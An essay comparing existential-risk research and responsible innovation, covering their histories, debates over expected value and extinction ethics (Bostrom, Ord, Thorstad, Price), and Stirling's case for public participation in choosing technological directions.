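# Existential-risk research and responsible innovation: shared concerns, disagreements and cooperation

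## The two research communities and where they came from

Existential-risk research and responsible innovation are academic fields that study the dangers of powerful technologies. Existential-risk researchers ask how humanity could die out, or lose most of its future, and what would prevent it. Responsible-innovation scholars ask who decides what technologies are for, who benefits and who is harmed, and how people outside the laboratory can influence those decisions before they are final. Both fields took their present shape after 2000, and both work on synthetic biology, climate engineering and artificial intelligence. They developed separately, with different founders, funders and journals.

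The two communities do have a common ancestor. In 1945 scientists from the Manhattan Project, which had built the atomic bomb, founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* because they were worried about the consequences of their work. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), a history of existential-risk research up to 2020, counts these scientists among the field's forerunners. *The past and future of RRI* (Rip, 2014), a sociologist's account of responsible innovation, mentions the same journal as one response to the physicists' loss of innocence. Existential-risk researchers took from the bomb the idea that humanity could end, while researchers in responsible innovation took the idea that scientists cannot leave the uses of their work to others.

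### Existential-risk research

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's future potential. A worldwide tyranny that never ended would count under the second part of this definition, even with billions of people alive under it. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of very large loss of life or damage to civilisation worldwide, whether or not humanity survives. A pandemic that killed a tenth of the world's people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one. Researchers disagree on the lower threshold for a global catastrophe. Among the definitions that Beard and Torres collect, one sets it at about 10 per cent of the world's population, or comparable damage, while others refer only to serious or significant harm.

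Scientific thought about extinction is fairly recent. Most naturalists denied that any species could die out until Georges Cuvier, around 1800, showed that some elephant-like bones belonged to extinct animals, the mammoth and the mastodon. Novelists began writing about the last human being soon afterwards, but before the Second World War scientists had no agreed account of anything that could kill everyone. Nuclear weapons then became a candidate, and in 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and others warned in a manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Two years later Russell and the physicist Joseph Rotblat started the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists met to discuss disarmament.

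Environmental warnings followed. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) warned about pesticides, and *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a report for the Club of Rome, used the first global computer models of population, resources and pollution. In 1980 Luis and Walter Alvarez proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up dust that blocked the sun. The idea helped prompt research on "nuclear winter", the hypothesis that soot from cities burning in a nuclear war would also block the sun and starve the survivors. The astronomer Carl Sagan publicised this hypothesis widely in 1983.

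By the early 2000s, the list of suspected threats also included engineered pathogens, artificial intelligence, nanotechnology and high-energy physics experiments. Martin Rees, a British cosmologist, surveyed them in *Our Final Century* (2003) and put civilisation's chance of surviving the century at about one in two. Beard and Torres think the estimate has little scientific value, but they credit the book with drawing attention to the subject.

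They date the field to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2002 paper "Existential Risks". Bostrom treated all such threats as a single class, whereas earlier writers had mostly studied them one at a time. He counted the loss of humanity's future as well as the deaths. He sorted the possible outcomes into four kinds: bangs (sudden extinction), crunches (human life continues but its further development is permanently blocked), shrieks (an advanced civilisation realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable) and whimpers (an advanced civilisation gradually loses what people value).

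Two ideas from Bostrom's work recur in policy debates. Differential technology development means delaying technologies that increase risk and advancing protective ones, so that protection arrives first. An information hazard is a risk from the spread of true information, such as a recipe for a more transmissible virus.

Institutions came next. Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Elon Musk was among the institute's funders, according to 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down*. Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh's *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* lists those that followed: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute in 2011, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, the Future of Life Institute in 2014, and smaller groups in Kyoto and Freiburg. Governments also showed some interest. The British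 chief scientific adviser's annual report for 2014 had a chapter on existential risk, and the Finnish government sponsored a report on it in 2017.

According to its closing statement, the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford shut on 16 April 2024, after the university's Faculty of Philosophy froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The statement also says that AI companies, government agencies and specialised research centres now pursue the institute's questions. This is the institute's view of its own legacy, but the list of other centres supports the main point that the field had long since stopped depending on Oxford.

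### Three waves

Existential-risk researchers disagree among themselves, and some of these disagreements resemble their disagreements with responsible-innovation scholars. Beard and Torres sort existential-risk research since 2002 into three "waves", each with its own values, definitions and methods.

The first wave of existential-risk research rested on transhumanism and total utilitarianism. Transhumanism is the view that people should use technology to go beyond their biological limits. Total utilitarianism holds that an act is right if it increases the sum of well-being, so additional happy lives count as a gain. On these premises, a catastrophe is anything that keeps humanity from a technologically mature future. The technologies that might bring about that future could also destroy it, so the early researchers mostly wanted to develop them safely rather than stop them.

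They borrowed the concerned scientists' "etiological approach", as Beard and Torres call it, which means tracing the steps from a single cause to disaster and looking for one that could be prevented. For nuclear weapons, the steps are war, firestorms, soot in the stratosphere and famine. The researchers also reasoned from humanity's place in time. The "doomsday argument", for instance, is that if a person alive today is a random draw from all the humans who will ever live, the end is probably nearer than it seems. Few outsiders found this persuasive. Few shared the underlying values either, which Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp later made part of a critique of the field from within.

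The second wave came with effective altruism, a movement that took shape from about 2009 and tries to work out how to do the most good with given resources. Many of its members adopted longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future deserves priority because most people who will ever live may live then. They ranked problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability, an approach that did not depend on transhumanism and led many of them to focus on controlling advanced AI and preventing engineered pandemics.

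Existential-risk researchers relied mainly on expected value and Bayesian probability. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Bayesian probability treats a probability as a degree of belief, so researchers can estimate the chance of an event that has never happened and revise the estimate as evidence comes in. In 2015, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord proposed redefining existential catastrophe in these terms, as an event that destroys a large fraction of expected value.

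This wave also brought money, which supported the older institutes and helped found new ones. Beard and Torres judged that, as of 2020, longtermist effective altruists made up a large part of the field, perhaps a significant majority.

Third-wave researchers moved away from single causes. In 2018, Shahar Avin and colleagues at the Cambridge centre proposed that a global catastrophe has three components: a critical system that breaks down, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or contain either. In a regional famine, a critical system breaks down but the failure doesn't spread worldwide. Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas, scholars of law and disaster policy in Copenhagen, distinguished hazards from vulnerabilities and exposures. A huge volcanic eruption, for example, is a hazard, the weakness of world agriculture is the vulnerability, and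 the dimming of the sun is the exposure that connects them. On this analysis, a modest shock could destroy a fragile society.

The philosopher and lawyer Karin Kuhlemann argued that her colleagues favored "sexy" risks, which are sudden, technological and easy to assign to a discipline, over "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and freshwater scarcity. Unsexy risks, in her account, build up slowly and do a great deal of damage long before anyone could call them existential. She also argued that the main evil of extinction is the suffering of the people it would kill, not the loss of future lives.

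The scheme is useful but not neutral. Both authors work in the field, Beard at the Cambridge centre from which much of the third wave came, and their history leads up to the position they favour. The categories also overlap. The authors discuss Bostrom's later work on the vulnerability of civilisation under the third wave while conceding that it keeps the older focus on hazards. They also say that the waves did not replace one another and that many scholars have moved between them, so it is safest to read the waves as three positions that researchers still hold. The third is plainly the closest to responsible innovation, because its adherents bring in more disciplines and do not require agreement on a single ethical theory.

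### Responsible innovation

Responsible innovation is an approach to governing research through anticipation, reflection, public inclusion and readiness to change course. The approach, known in European policy documents as responsible research and innovation (RRI), did not originate in a single paper.

Responsible innovation has its oldest origins in technology assessment, which studies a technology's likely social effects to inform decisions about it. *Reviewing responsible research and innovation* (Cuppen, van de Grift and Pesch, 2019) lists several later variants, including participatory assessment, which involves the public, and real-time assessment, which runs alongside the research. Responsible innovation also grew out of the work on ethical, legal and social aspects that accompanied large scientific programmes such as the Human Genome Project. Social scientists and philosophers had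 often been an add-on to research projects, and scholars of responsible innovation wanted to make them part of the projects themselves.

They took biotechnology as a warning. Molecular biologists had met at Asilomar in California in 1975 to agree safety rules for recombinant DNA, but the disputes over genetically modified food that broke out in Europe in the 1990s went well beyond safety. Regulators asked whether a given crop was dangerous, while many objectors wanted to know who needed it, who would profit, and whether there were better ways to feed people. According to Rip, when the public contests the promises made for new technologies, promoters commonly reply that people do not understand and need to have the wonders explained to them again.

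Rip finds two kinds of concern in the early 2000s, when governments began to spend heavily on nanotechnology. Campaigners and commentators feared harm from a new and uncertain technology, while its promoters feared that the public would reject it as it had rejected genetically modified crops. Responsible innovation therefore began with mixed motives, and critics have suspected ever since that it exists to win public acceptance for new products.

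A review of the American nanotechnology programme defined responsible development as a balance between maximising benefits and minimising harms. The European Commission's 2008 code of conduct called for something broader, a "general culture of responsibility" in the face of challenges that no one could yet foresee. The phrase "responsible research and innovation" seems to date from December 2007, when Rip and a colleague used it for a workshop with nanotechnologists. He recalls that they chose it to keep the discussion from being only about risk.

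In 2011 René von Schomberg, an official at the European Commission, gave one of the definitions of RRI that most scholars now cite. He described it as a transparent, interactive process in which innovators and other members of society become responsive to one another, with the aim of making both the innovation process and its products ethically acceptable, sustainable and socially desirable.

Jack Stilgoe, Richard Owen and Phil Macnaghten focused on the process. Their 2013 paper, "Developing a framework for responsible innovation", describes four dimensions of responsible innovation. To illustrate them, suppose a laboratory plans to release mosquitoes engineered to stop the spread of malaria.

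- Anticipation is preparing for a range of possible futures, as distinct from predicting which will happen. The team would consider what it would do if the parasite adapted, or if the insects crossed a border.
- Reflexivity means that researchers and their institutions examine their own assumptions, for example that malaria calls for a genetic solution at all.
- Inclusion means bringing in the people with a stake, here above all those who live where the release would happen, early enough for their views to matter.
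- Responsiveness is the capacity to change direction as a result. If the team would go ahead on the same plan whatever it heard, the other three have achieved nothing.

Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) turned these into verbs for the scientists it funds: anticipate, reflect, engage, act. In guidance last updated in January 2026, it tells them to explore possible impacts without trying to predict them, reflect on their own motives, open the questions to wider debate, and use all this to influence the direction of the research. The council leaves the method to researchers and accepts that detailed consideration may be premature or unwarranted in some projects. Students in its centres for doctoral training must take a course in the framework, according to the University of Glasgow's *Responsible Innovation*. The framework is aimed at research culture, meaning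 the norms, incentives and habits that shape what scientists choose to do.

RRI has fared less well in European Union funding. The Commission adopted the term in 2011 and wrote it into Horizon 2020, its 2014–2020 research programme, under six "keys": public engagement, gender equality, science education, open access, ethics and governance. Cuppen and colleagues report a finding by the sociologist Stevienna de Saille that the eurozone crisis had by then changed the meaning of the concept. EU institutions came to present RRI as a way to speed up innovation for growth, and it lost its moral content. Horizon Europe, which followed in 2021, has no successor to the dedicated Science with and for Society programme, which had funded much of the research on RRI. Some of the keys, including open science and gender equality, remain as separate requirements. Rip had written in 2014 that the label might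 lose its force as a policy fashion while some good practices remained.

Responsible innovation has kept growing as a field of scholarship. In *Responsible innovation scholarship*, Fisher, Smolka and colleagues (2024) reviewed the first ten years of the *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, which opened in 2014 and had by then published slightly more than 300 articles. They list over sixty named frameworks and neighbouring concepts from the journal and call the central idea "underdetermined, contested, and encompassing". They regard the variety as healthy, but it makes it hard to say whether a given project has innovated responsibly. When Cuppen and colleagues sorted the literature up to early 2017, they found that the largest group of papers dealt with theory and that fewer reported on methods in use.

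### The Collingridge dilemma

Both fields face a problem that David Collingridge set out in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, redesigning or even banning it causes little disruption, but too little is known about its effects to show that either is necessary. By the time the evidence is in, the technology is hard to change because companies have built factories, customers have formed habits and workers depend on it for their jobs.

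With fuels made from food crops, for example, public argument about the effects on land and on the poor took off only once the industry was under way and farmers and refiners were already committed. In *Making Responsible Innovation Matter*, Raman (2014) draws on her work on the history of bioenergy to show that researchers who promoted the technology had widely anticipated changes in land use and the spread of single-crop farming, but were in no position to do anything about them. Better foresight alone would therefore not have been enough.

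### How the two groups compare

| | Existential-risk research | Responsible innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Main disciplines | Philosophy, natural science and computer science; lately also disaster studies, law and public policy | Science and technology studies, sociology, ethics of technology, innovation policy |
| Main funders | Private donors and foundations, many with ties to effective altruism | National research councils and the European Commission |
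| Where the work appears | Books, institute reports, and journals with a wider remit such as *Futures* | *Journal of Responsible Innovation*, *Research Policy* |
| Typical questions | Could this end civilisation? How likely is it? What would prevent it? | Why do this at all? Who benefits? Who decides? What are the alternatives? |

The difference in funding probably matters more than it appears to. Beard and Torres raise the possibility that some existential-risk researchers have kept criticisms of effective altruism to themselves for fear of losing funding. Responsible-innovation scholars depend on public bodies whose job is to promote research, and the change in RRI's meaning during the eurozone crisis suggests that this dependence can harm the field.

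A person can belong to both groups. In 2018 Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh, both then at the Cambridge centre, introduced a special issue of *Futures* on catastrophic risk that included papers on the social responsibility of scientists and the public's role in governing technology. Currie's own paper was about SPICE, a British climate-engineering project whose planned outdoor test was cancelled in 2012. Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten had used the same project as the case study for their four dimensions. People from the two groups can also support the same measure for different reasons, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls an incompletely theorised agreement. For example, one person might support a rule that companies must screen orders for synthetic DNA because it could help prevent an engineered pandemic, while another might support it because it would make the industry more answerable to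 the public.

Responsible innovation is distinct from AI ethics, which studies moral problems such as bias, privacy and accountability for automated decisions in one family of technologies. Responsible innovation took shape around nanotechnology but applies to any technology, and it covers the whole course of research from the choice of problem onwards. UKRI's *Responsible innovation*, a statement by the umbrella body for Britain's research councils, describes the approach as going beyond ethics, public engagement, risk and regulation.

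AI ethicists and responsible-innovation scholars tend to emphasise different questions about a technology such as face recognition. An AI ethicist will typically want to know whether the system makes more mistakes with some groups of people than with others, while a responsible-innovation scholar will want to know who asked for it and what else the money could have bought. Many AI ethicists ask those questions too, and ideas pass between the fields in both directions. For example, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, teaches the EPSRC framework in its course material, under the heading *Defining Responsible Research and Innovation*.

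## The case for putting the worst outcomes first

Existential-risk researchers want scientists and governments to give special weight to the worst things a technology could do, even when those things are unlikely. They defend a weak claim, that risks of human extinction deserve more attention than they get, and a strong claim, that reducing those risks outweighs nearly everything else anyone could do for humanity. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes*, a paper posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives two reasons for averting nuclear wars, pandemics and AI disasters: they could kill billions of people, and they could end humanity or permanently wreck civilisation. Concern for people alive today gives grounds for the weak claim, but the strong claim depends on the value of the future that extinction would destroy.

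### Why extinction differs from other disasters

The British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, asked readers to compare three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see a greater difference between peace and the first war, which accounts for nearly all the deaths. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. The Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last one per cent might prevent almost all of human history from ever happening.

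He expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would object to the loss of future happiness. People who see little value in the mere sum of happiness, and care more about science, art and progress towards a just world, would also regard extinction as extremely bad because it would prevent the highest achievements of these kinds, which would still lie in the future.

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom built Parfit's comparison into a general method for ranking risks by scope, severity and probability. Scope runs from one person to all future generations. Severity runs from barely noticeable to "crushing", which means death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life. A stolen car is personal in scope and endurable in severity, while a genocide is crushing for one group of people. An existential catastrophe is crushing for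 all or almost all future generations, so for any given probability it is the most serious kind of risk.

Bostrom also argues that the usual way of managing danger would fail for existential risks. Societies mostly wait for an accident, limit the damage and then improve their rules, but nobody can learn from an extinction. This is the extreme case of the Collingridge dilemma, since the decisive evidence would arrive when no one was left to use it. Precautions therefore have to work the first time. Bostrom admits that few institutions can manage this and that clumsy attempts could backfire, for instance if a government used a speculative threat to justify aggression or restrictions on civil liberties.

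He expects markets and governments to neglect the problem. Safety from extinction is a global public good, because everyone benefits from it, including those who paid nothing. A country that paid for it would get only a small part of the benefit, so each country has a reason to let others pay. Even a world government would provide too little of it, because most of the people who would benefit are not yet born and can neither vote nor pay. Indifference is probably not the main cause of the neglect. When Stefan Schubert and colleagues at Oxford surveyed 183 Americans, almost 80 per cent thought extinction would be bad, according to The Psychologist, and participants strongly agreed that there is a moral obligation to prevent it.

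In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. He estimates the risk from natural causes such as asteroids and volcanoes at about one in ten thousand per century, and the risk from climate change at about one in a thousand. He attributes much of the rest to engineered pandemics and to AI systems whose goals conflict with those of humans. Ord also complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on preventing its own destruction. The philosopher David Thorstad cites all these figures in *High risk, low reward* (2023), but rejects the conclusion that many of Ord's readers draw from them.

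### What the numbers depend on

Suppose a new technology has a 1-in-1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive. The expected number of deaths is 8 billion divided by 1,000, or 8 million. In this example either everyone dies or no one does, so the figure is useful for comparing the risk with other problems that compete for the same money, not for predicting the death toll. If the chance is one in a million, the expected number falls to 8,000, and a health programme certain to save 10,000 lives would do more good than removing the risk. For someone who counts only people now alive, the conclusion depends heavily on the probability.

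Counting future generations changes this. Bostrom's most cautious estimate assumes that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for the next billion years. If each person lives about a century, that makes 10^16 (ten quadrillion) future lives.

| Chance of extinction | Expected deaths among people alive now | Expected future lives lost, on Bostrom's most cautious estimate |
|---|---|---|
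| 1 in 1,000 | 8 million | 10 trillion |
| 1 in a million | 8,000 | 10 billion |
| 1 in a billion | 8 | 10 million |

Probability still matters in the right-hand column, but even a one-in-a-billion chance now looks worse than most disasters in history. Bostrom calculates that lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as saving a million lives. He derives from this a rule of thumb, "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He thinks the rule should dominate when people act for humanity as a whole, but he does not regard it as absolute, because there are other moral ends.

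Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, holds that, other things being equal, a world in which she does not have a third child is exactly as good as one in which she does. On a view like hers, a life that never begins is not a loss, so most of the right-hand column is not a loss either. Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, accepts that the priority of preventing extinction depends heavily on whether such lives count as losses, and on whether further periods of human flourishing add less and less value.

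Bostrom replies that other moral outlooks also condemn extinction. He quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who regards the human future as a vast shared project to which people owe some loyalty. People may also have a duty to hand on what earlier generations left them. These are good reasons to care about survival, but they do not quantify its importance, and it is hard to see how loyalty to a project could make a one-in-a-billion risk more urgent than a famine. The reply therefore supports the weak claim much more than the strong one.

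A further objection is that nobody has the data to estimate the probability of human extinction, since it has never happened. Bostrom concedes that the usual estimates of 10 to 20 per cent for this century rely heavily on subjective judgement. One of them, 19 per cent by 2100, is the median answer from an informal poll of conference participants in 2008. Extinction also seems hard to bring about. The review *Extinction of the human species* (2025) points out that a catastrophe would have to eliminate virtually everyone, across all the environments in which people live, and leave any survivors unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

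Bostrom answers that a risk can be hard to quantify without being negligible. If you cannot tell whether a cave contains a hungry lion, the cave is unsafe for you even if it turns out to be empty. He also considers an experiment that scientists calculate has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that their calculation contains a serious mistake is probably much higher than that, so most of the real risk may come from the possibility that they are wrong. This is a good argument against complacency, but it does not show whether the right figure is one in a thousand or one in a million, and the example above depends on which it is.

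Researchers can at least break their guess at the probability of extinction into parts. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton‐Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) divides a catastrophe into three stages, each with its own defence: prevention aims to keep it from starting, response to keep it from growing to a global scale, and resilience to keep it from reaching everyone. A pandemic ends humanity only if all three fail. Epidemiologists know something about how outbreaks start and spread, so the guesswork is greatest at the last stage. A government can also lower the risk by improving whichever defence costs least to improve, without first settling the overall probability.

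The bottom row of the table raises a problem that better data would not solve. If large enough stakes can make up for any improbability, then you should give your wallet to a stranger who promises an astronomical reward for it, provided that the promised reward grows faster than your doubts. Philosophers call this Pascal's mugging. Some respond by putting an upper limit on how good an outcome can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, explains that with such a limit, for any given sacrifice there is a probability so small that no prize would justify it. But the limit also means that defenders of the strong claim can no longer keep multiplying the value of the future by the number of people in it.

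*Beyond Existential Risk* also rejects maxipok, even though it accepts that the long-run future matters enormously. In its example, terrorists with advanced bioweapons create a 1 per cent chance of extinction this century, which a strong world government would remove. But that government would also permanently reduce cultural diversity and increase authoritarian control, making every future century 5 per cent less valuable. Maxipok favours the world government, even though this gives up 5 per cent of the future's value to avoid a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it. The paper concludes that people who care about the long term should also work on the institutions, values and distribution of power that this century might make permanent. That leads at least some longtermists back to the question of who decides, which is where responsible-innovation scholars start.

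### High risk can make prevention less valuable

Thorstad's objection is the most surprising, because he grants his opponents' ethics and their alarming estimates of extinction risk, then argues that a higher risk often makes prevention less valuable.

His simplest model gives every century of human life the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is *v*(1 − *r*)/*r*. With a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, the future is worth 999 centuries. With a risk of 20 per cent, it is worth four centuries, because humanity would probably not last much longer whatever anyone did now.

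Suppose every century has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*, and a policy cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* without changing the risk in later centuries. The policy raises the chance of surviving this century by *f* × *r*. Survival is worth *v*/*r*, counting this century and everything after it, so *r* cancels out and the policy is worth *fv*. Halving the risk is therefore worth half a century of human life, whether the risk was 20 per cent or 2 per cent. That is a great deal, but no such policy can be worth more than one century, and one that cut the risk by a trillionth might do less good than lifting several people out of poverty.

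Bostrom's figure of ten quadrillion future lives requires humanity to last ten million centuries, with a billion people alive at a time. At a 20 per cent risk per century, the expected future shrinks to about four billion lives. A one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then mean a loss of roughly 4,000 expected future lives, instead of ten billion.

Thorstad tries several ways to rescue the strong claim. To allow for larger and happier populations, he lets the value of each century grow with the square of the number of centuries that have passed. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth nearly 50,000 present-day centuries if the background risk is 0.2 per cent, but only 4.5 if it is 20 per cent. He also considers a single policy that cuts the risk by a tenth in every future century. Without growth, and with a 20 per cent risk, this policy is worth five-ninths of a century.

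The most promising way to save the argument is what Thorstad calls the time of perils hypothesis, after a phrase of Carl Sagan's. It holds that the risk is high now, while humanity learns to handle dangerous technologies, but will later fall to almost nothing. If the risk stays at 20 per cent a century for two centuries and then drops to 0.01 per cent, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 160 centuries of human existence. If the high risk lasts twenty centuries, the same cut is worth three. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 per cent daily chance of dying, one for a weekend and the other for a year. The first should spend heavily on staying alive, but the second will almost certainly die within the year and would do better to enjoy the time left.

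One reason to think the danger will pass quickly is that humanity may grow wiser, as Ord, following Sagan, hopes, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen or how far it would lower the risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner uses an economic model to argue that richer societies will spend more on safety because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose. Thorstad replies that the model ties the risk to consumption, whereas people who fear engineered viruses and advanced AI are worried about technological progress itself. Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids, but not necessarily from pathogens, which people could carry to Mars.

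Thorstad leaves aside what may be the most important argument. Some researchers think that advanced AI, if it goes well, could end the dangerous period, for example by putting civilisation under the control of a single body able to manage the remaining risks. Anyone who believes this can accept Thorstad's mathematics and still hold the strong claim. The best reading of his result is that anyone who thinks the risk is high now, and also claims that reducing it has astronomical value, has to explain why the danger will soon be over. The weak claim holds either way. Thorstad allows that some precautions may be worth their cost for the benefit of people alive today, and he has some sympathy for Ord's complaint about ice cream.

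### A responsibility that does not need the strong claim

Huw Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues for taking extreme risks seriously without counting future generations. His principle comes from ordinary safety management: the more disastrous a possible failure, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He also draws on the philosopher Heather Douglas's idea that institutions are responsible for the consequences of their errors and should set their standards of evidence accordingly. For example, an emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting an innocent one.

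Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, a contractor, had warned managers six months earlier that rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail. On the eve of the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they argued for hours for a delay. The company first agreed with them, then gave way after NASA officials reacted with scorn. NASA's managers later said they aimed for a catastrophic failure no more than once in 100,000 launches. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the inquiry, found that the engineers he asked put the risk at about one in 100.

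Price uses the case to answer the objection about missing data. NASA had no large statistical trials either, but it still had to decide whether to launch, and the sensible course was to listen to the people who understood the seals. The case also shows how unreliable risk estimates can be. Managers and engineers who worked on the same machine gave estimates that differed by a factor of a thousand, which is the difference between 8 million and 8,000 expected deaths in the example above. There is no reason to expect closer agreement about technologies that nobody has built yet.

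Price then applies the principle to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that dismissed talk of existential risk from AI as fearmongering. He objects that some of the field's leading scientists had raised the risk, and that the editors could not have had the expertise to rule it out with the certainty that such stakes require. He does not claim to know that the risk is real. He suggests that the acceptable risk for a danger to the whole species should be no higher than that of a serious accident on a commercial flight, which he puts at about one in ten million.

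On Pascal's mugging, Price agrees that a principle would be useless if it blocked every project on the strength of someone's wild claim. He replies that in practice people must rely on the expertise of those who raise the alarm, and that the probabilities experts give for an AI catastrophe are far from tiny. These probabilities are also subjective estimates, so both replies depend on how far one trusts the experts.

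Price has less to say about the harm false alarms do. Douglas's courtroom example shows that a mistaken precaution can also do serious harm, and holding back a useful medicine or energy source causes deaths. Price's principle is a strong reason to investigate an unlikely catastrophe and not to mock those who warn of it, but it doesn't establish how much a society should give up to avoid one.

### What a list of values leaves out

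Even the weak claim makes responsible innovation look incomplete, because neither the six keys of Horizon 2020 nor von Schomberg's definition ranks harms by how bad they are. A team might plan to make a flu virus spread more easily between mammals in order to learn which mutations to watch for. It could do well on several of the keys by consulting the public, recruiting fairly and publishing its full results. But publishing the results might be the most dangerous thing it could do, because they would tell others how to make the virus. On Bostrom's grid, preventing a pandemic clearly takes priority over publishing in full, since a pandemic could be global and crushing, while the loss from restricted publication is endurable.

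The four dimensions of Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten accommodate such worries better. A team that took anticipation seriously would probably consider an escaped virus, and responsiveness would allow it to stop. But the framework does not specify how severe a possible harm must be before the team has a duty to stop, or whether a small chance of a pandemic should count for more than a large chance of a wasted grant. An existential-risk researcher would want the team to examine the worst case first and to demand stronger evidence of safety the more people it could kill. Differential technology development also presupposes ranking harms by severity, as does Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that some future discovery could put the means of destroying civilisation within reach of small groups.

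## The case for putting public purposes and participation first

Responsible-innovation scholars accept that some harms are worse than others, but they object that officials often discuss nothing about a technology except harm. A new crop could pass every test for food safety and harm to wildlife and still drive small farmers off their land because only large farms can afford it. The public money behind it might have fed more people if the government had spent it on grain stores. Although the crop works as intended, somebody chose the purpose of the research, some people gained and others lost, and the losers probably had no say.

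### Choosing a direction

Stirling (2014), in *Towards innovation democracy*, gives this argument its most political form. Stirling, a science-policy researcher at the University of Sussex, wrote the original version for the British chief scientific adviser's report that also had a chapter on existential risk. He sees innovation as a series of branching paths and rejects the idea that it is a race along a single track, on which a country can only go faster or slower. In his view, the questions that matter are which way to go, what the alternatives are, who says so and why.

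His main example is food, where people argue for or against genetically modified crops as if there were no alternatives. Plant breeders produced "scuba rice", which survives floods, by crossing varieties and using genetic markers to select the offspring, without any genes from other species. He argues that genetic modification usually differs from the alternatives because companies can recover their investment through patents or by selling a matching weedkiller. Seed sharing, mixed planting, better storage and land reform may do more for poor farmers but earn less for investors, so they get less support. He sees the same pattern in medicine, where researchers focus more on the illnesses of the rich than those of the poor, and more on treatment than prevention.

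These examples establish that there is a choice. They don't establish that the neglected option is better, because he compares no yields or costs.

Early choices also tend to last. The QWERTY keyboard layout was a solution to jamming in nineteenth-century typewriters, and it has remained in use after both the typewriter and the jamming problem disappeared. Sometimes companies lock a choice in deliberately. Fuel producers promoted lead as a petrol additive over alcohol-based products, which were less profitable, even though people knew very early that those products were less harmful.

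This is the Collingridge dilemma again, and Stirling partly answers it. When a technology is new, nobody knows its effects, but the motives, interests and incentives behind it are usually much clearer, so the public can examine its purposes early and with some confidence. Owen, Stilgoe and colleagues, in *A Framework for Responsible Innovation*, likewise insist that reflection should cover the purposes of research as well as its products.

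The answer is only partial because good purposes can have terrible effects. The chemists who developed chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) around 1930 wanted a refrigerant that would not poison people or catch fire. A public meeting would probably have supported their work, and CFCs would still have damaged the ozone layer.

Stirling argues for asking the public, even though experts know more, because experts who start from different but equally reasonable assumptions often rank the same options in opposite orders. Their knowledge is necessary, but the choice also depends on values, on which an engineer has no special authority. He also credits outsiders with good ideas. Denmark's wind industry, for instance, owes much to the anti-nuclear movement of the 1970s. He warns against romanticising such movements, which deserve the same scepticism as companies. He wants participation to influence what researchers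 work on, not to win acceptance for what they have already decided.

### Four kinds of incomplete knowledge

Regulators usually assess a technology by the expected value of its benefits and harms. Stirling thinks this method works for familiar, frequent dangers that change slowly. For new technologies, he distinguishes three other conditions in which the calculation either has no single answer or leaves out what matters most.

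| Condition | What people know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | The possible outcomes and their probabilities | Accidents in a city's transport system |
| Uncertainty | The possible outcomes, but no single set of probabilities that the evidence supports | Chemicals that may disrupt hormones |
| Ambiguity | People disagree about which outcomes matter, or how to compare them | Rival strategies for farming or energy |
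| Ignorance | Some outcomes have not occurred to anyone | CFCs, before anyone suspected damage to the ozone layer |

Suppose a new pesticide would prevent 100 deaths from hunger but might cause an illness that would kill 10,000 people. If the chance of the illness is 0.1 per cent, the expected number of deaths from it is 10, and the pesticide appears worth using. If the chance is 5 per cent, the expected number is 500, and the pesticide appears far too dangerous. When competent experts can defend any figure in that range, the calculation cannot settle whether to use the pesticide, so the decision is effectively made by whoever chooses the figure.

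Ambiguity would remain even if everyone agreed on the probabilities. Some people would count the loss of songbirds as a serious harm and others would not. Some would give extra weight to deaths among farm workers who never agreed to the danger. Stirling cites the economist Kenneth Arrow's proof that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions in every case. Stirling takes this to mean that no analyst can calculate the one correct balance between competing values.

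That is fair, but it matters less for the worst outcomes. If everyone ranks an outcome last, any sensible method of combining their rankings will too, and almost everyone would put human extinction at or near the bottom. People still disagree about how much they should give up to avoid it.

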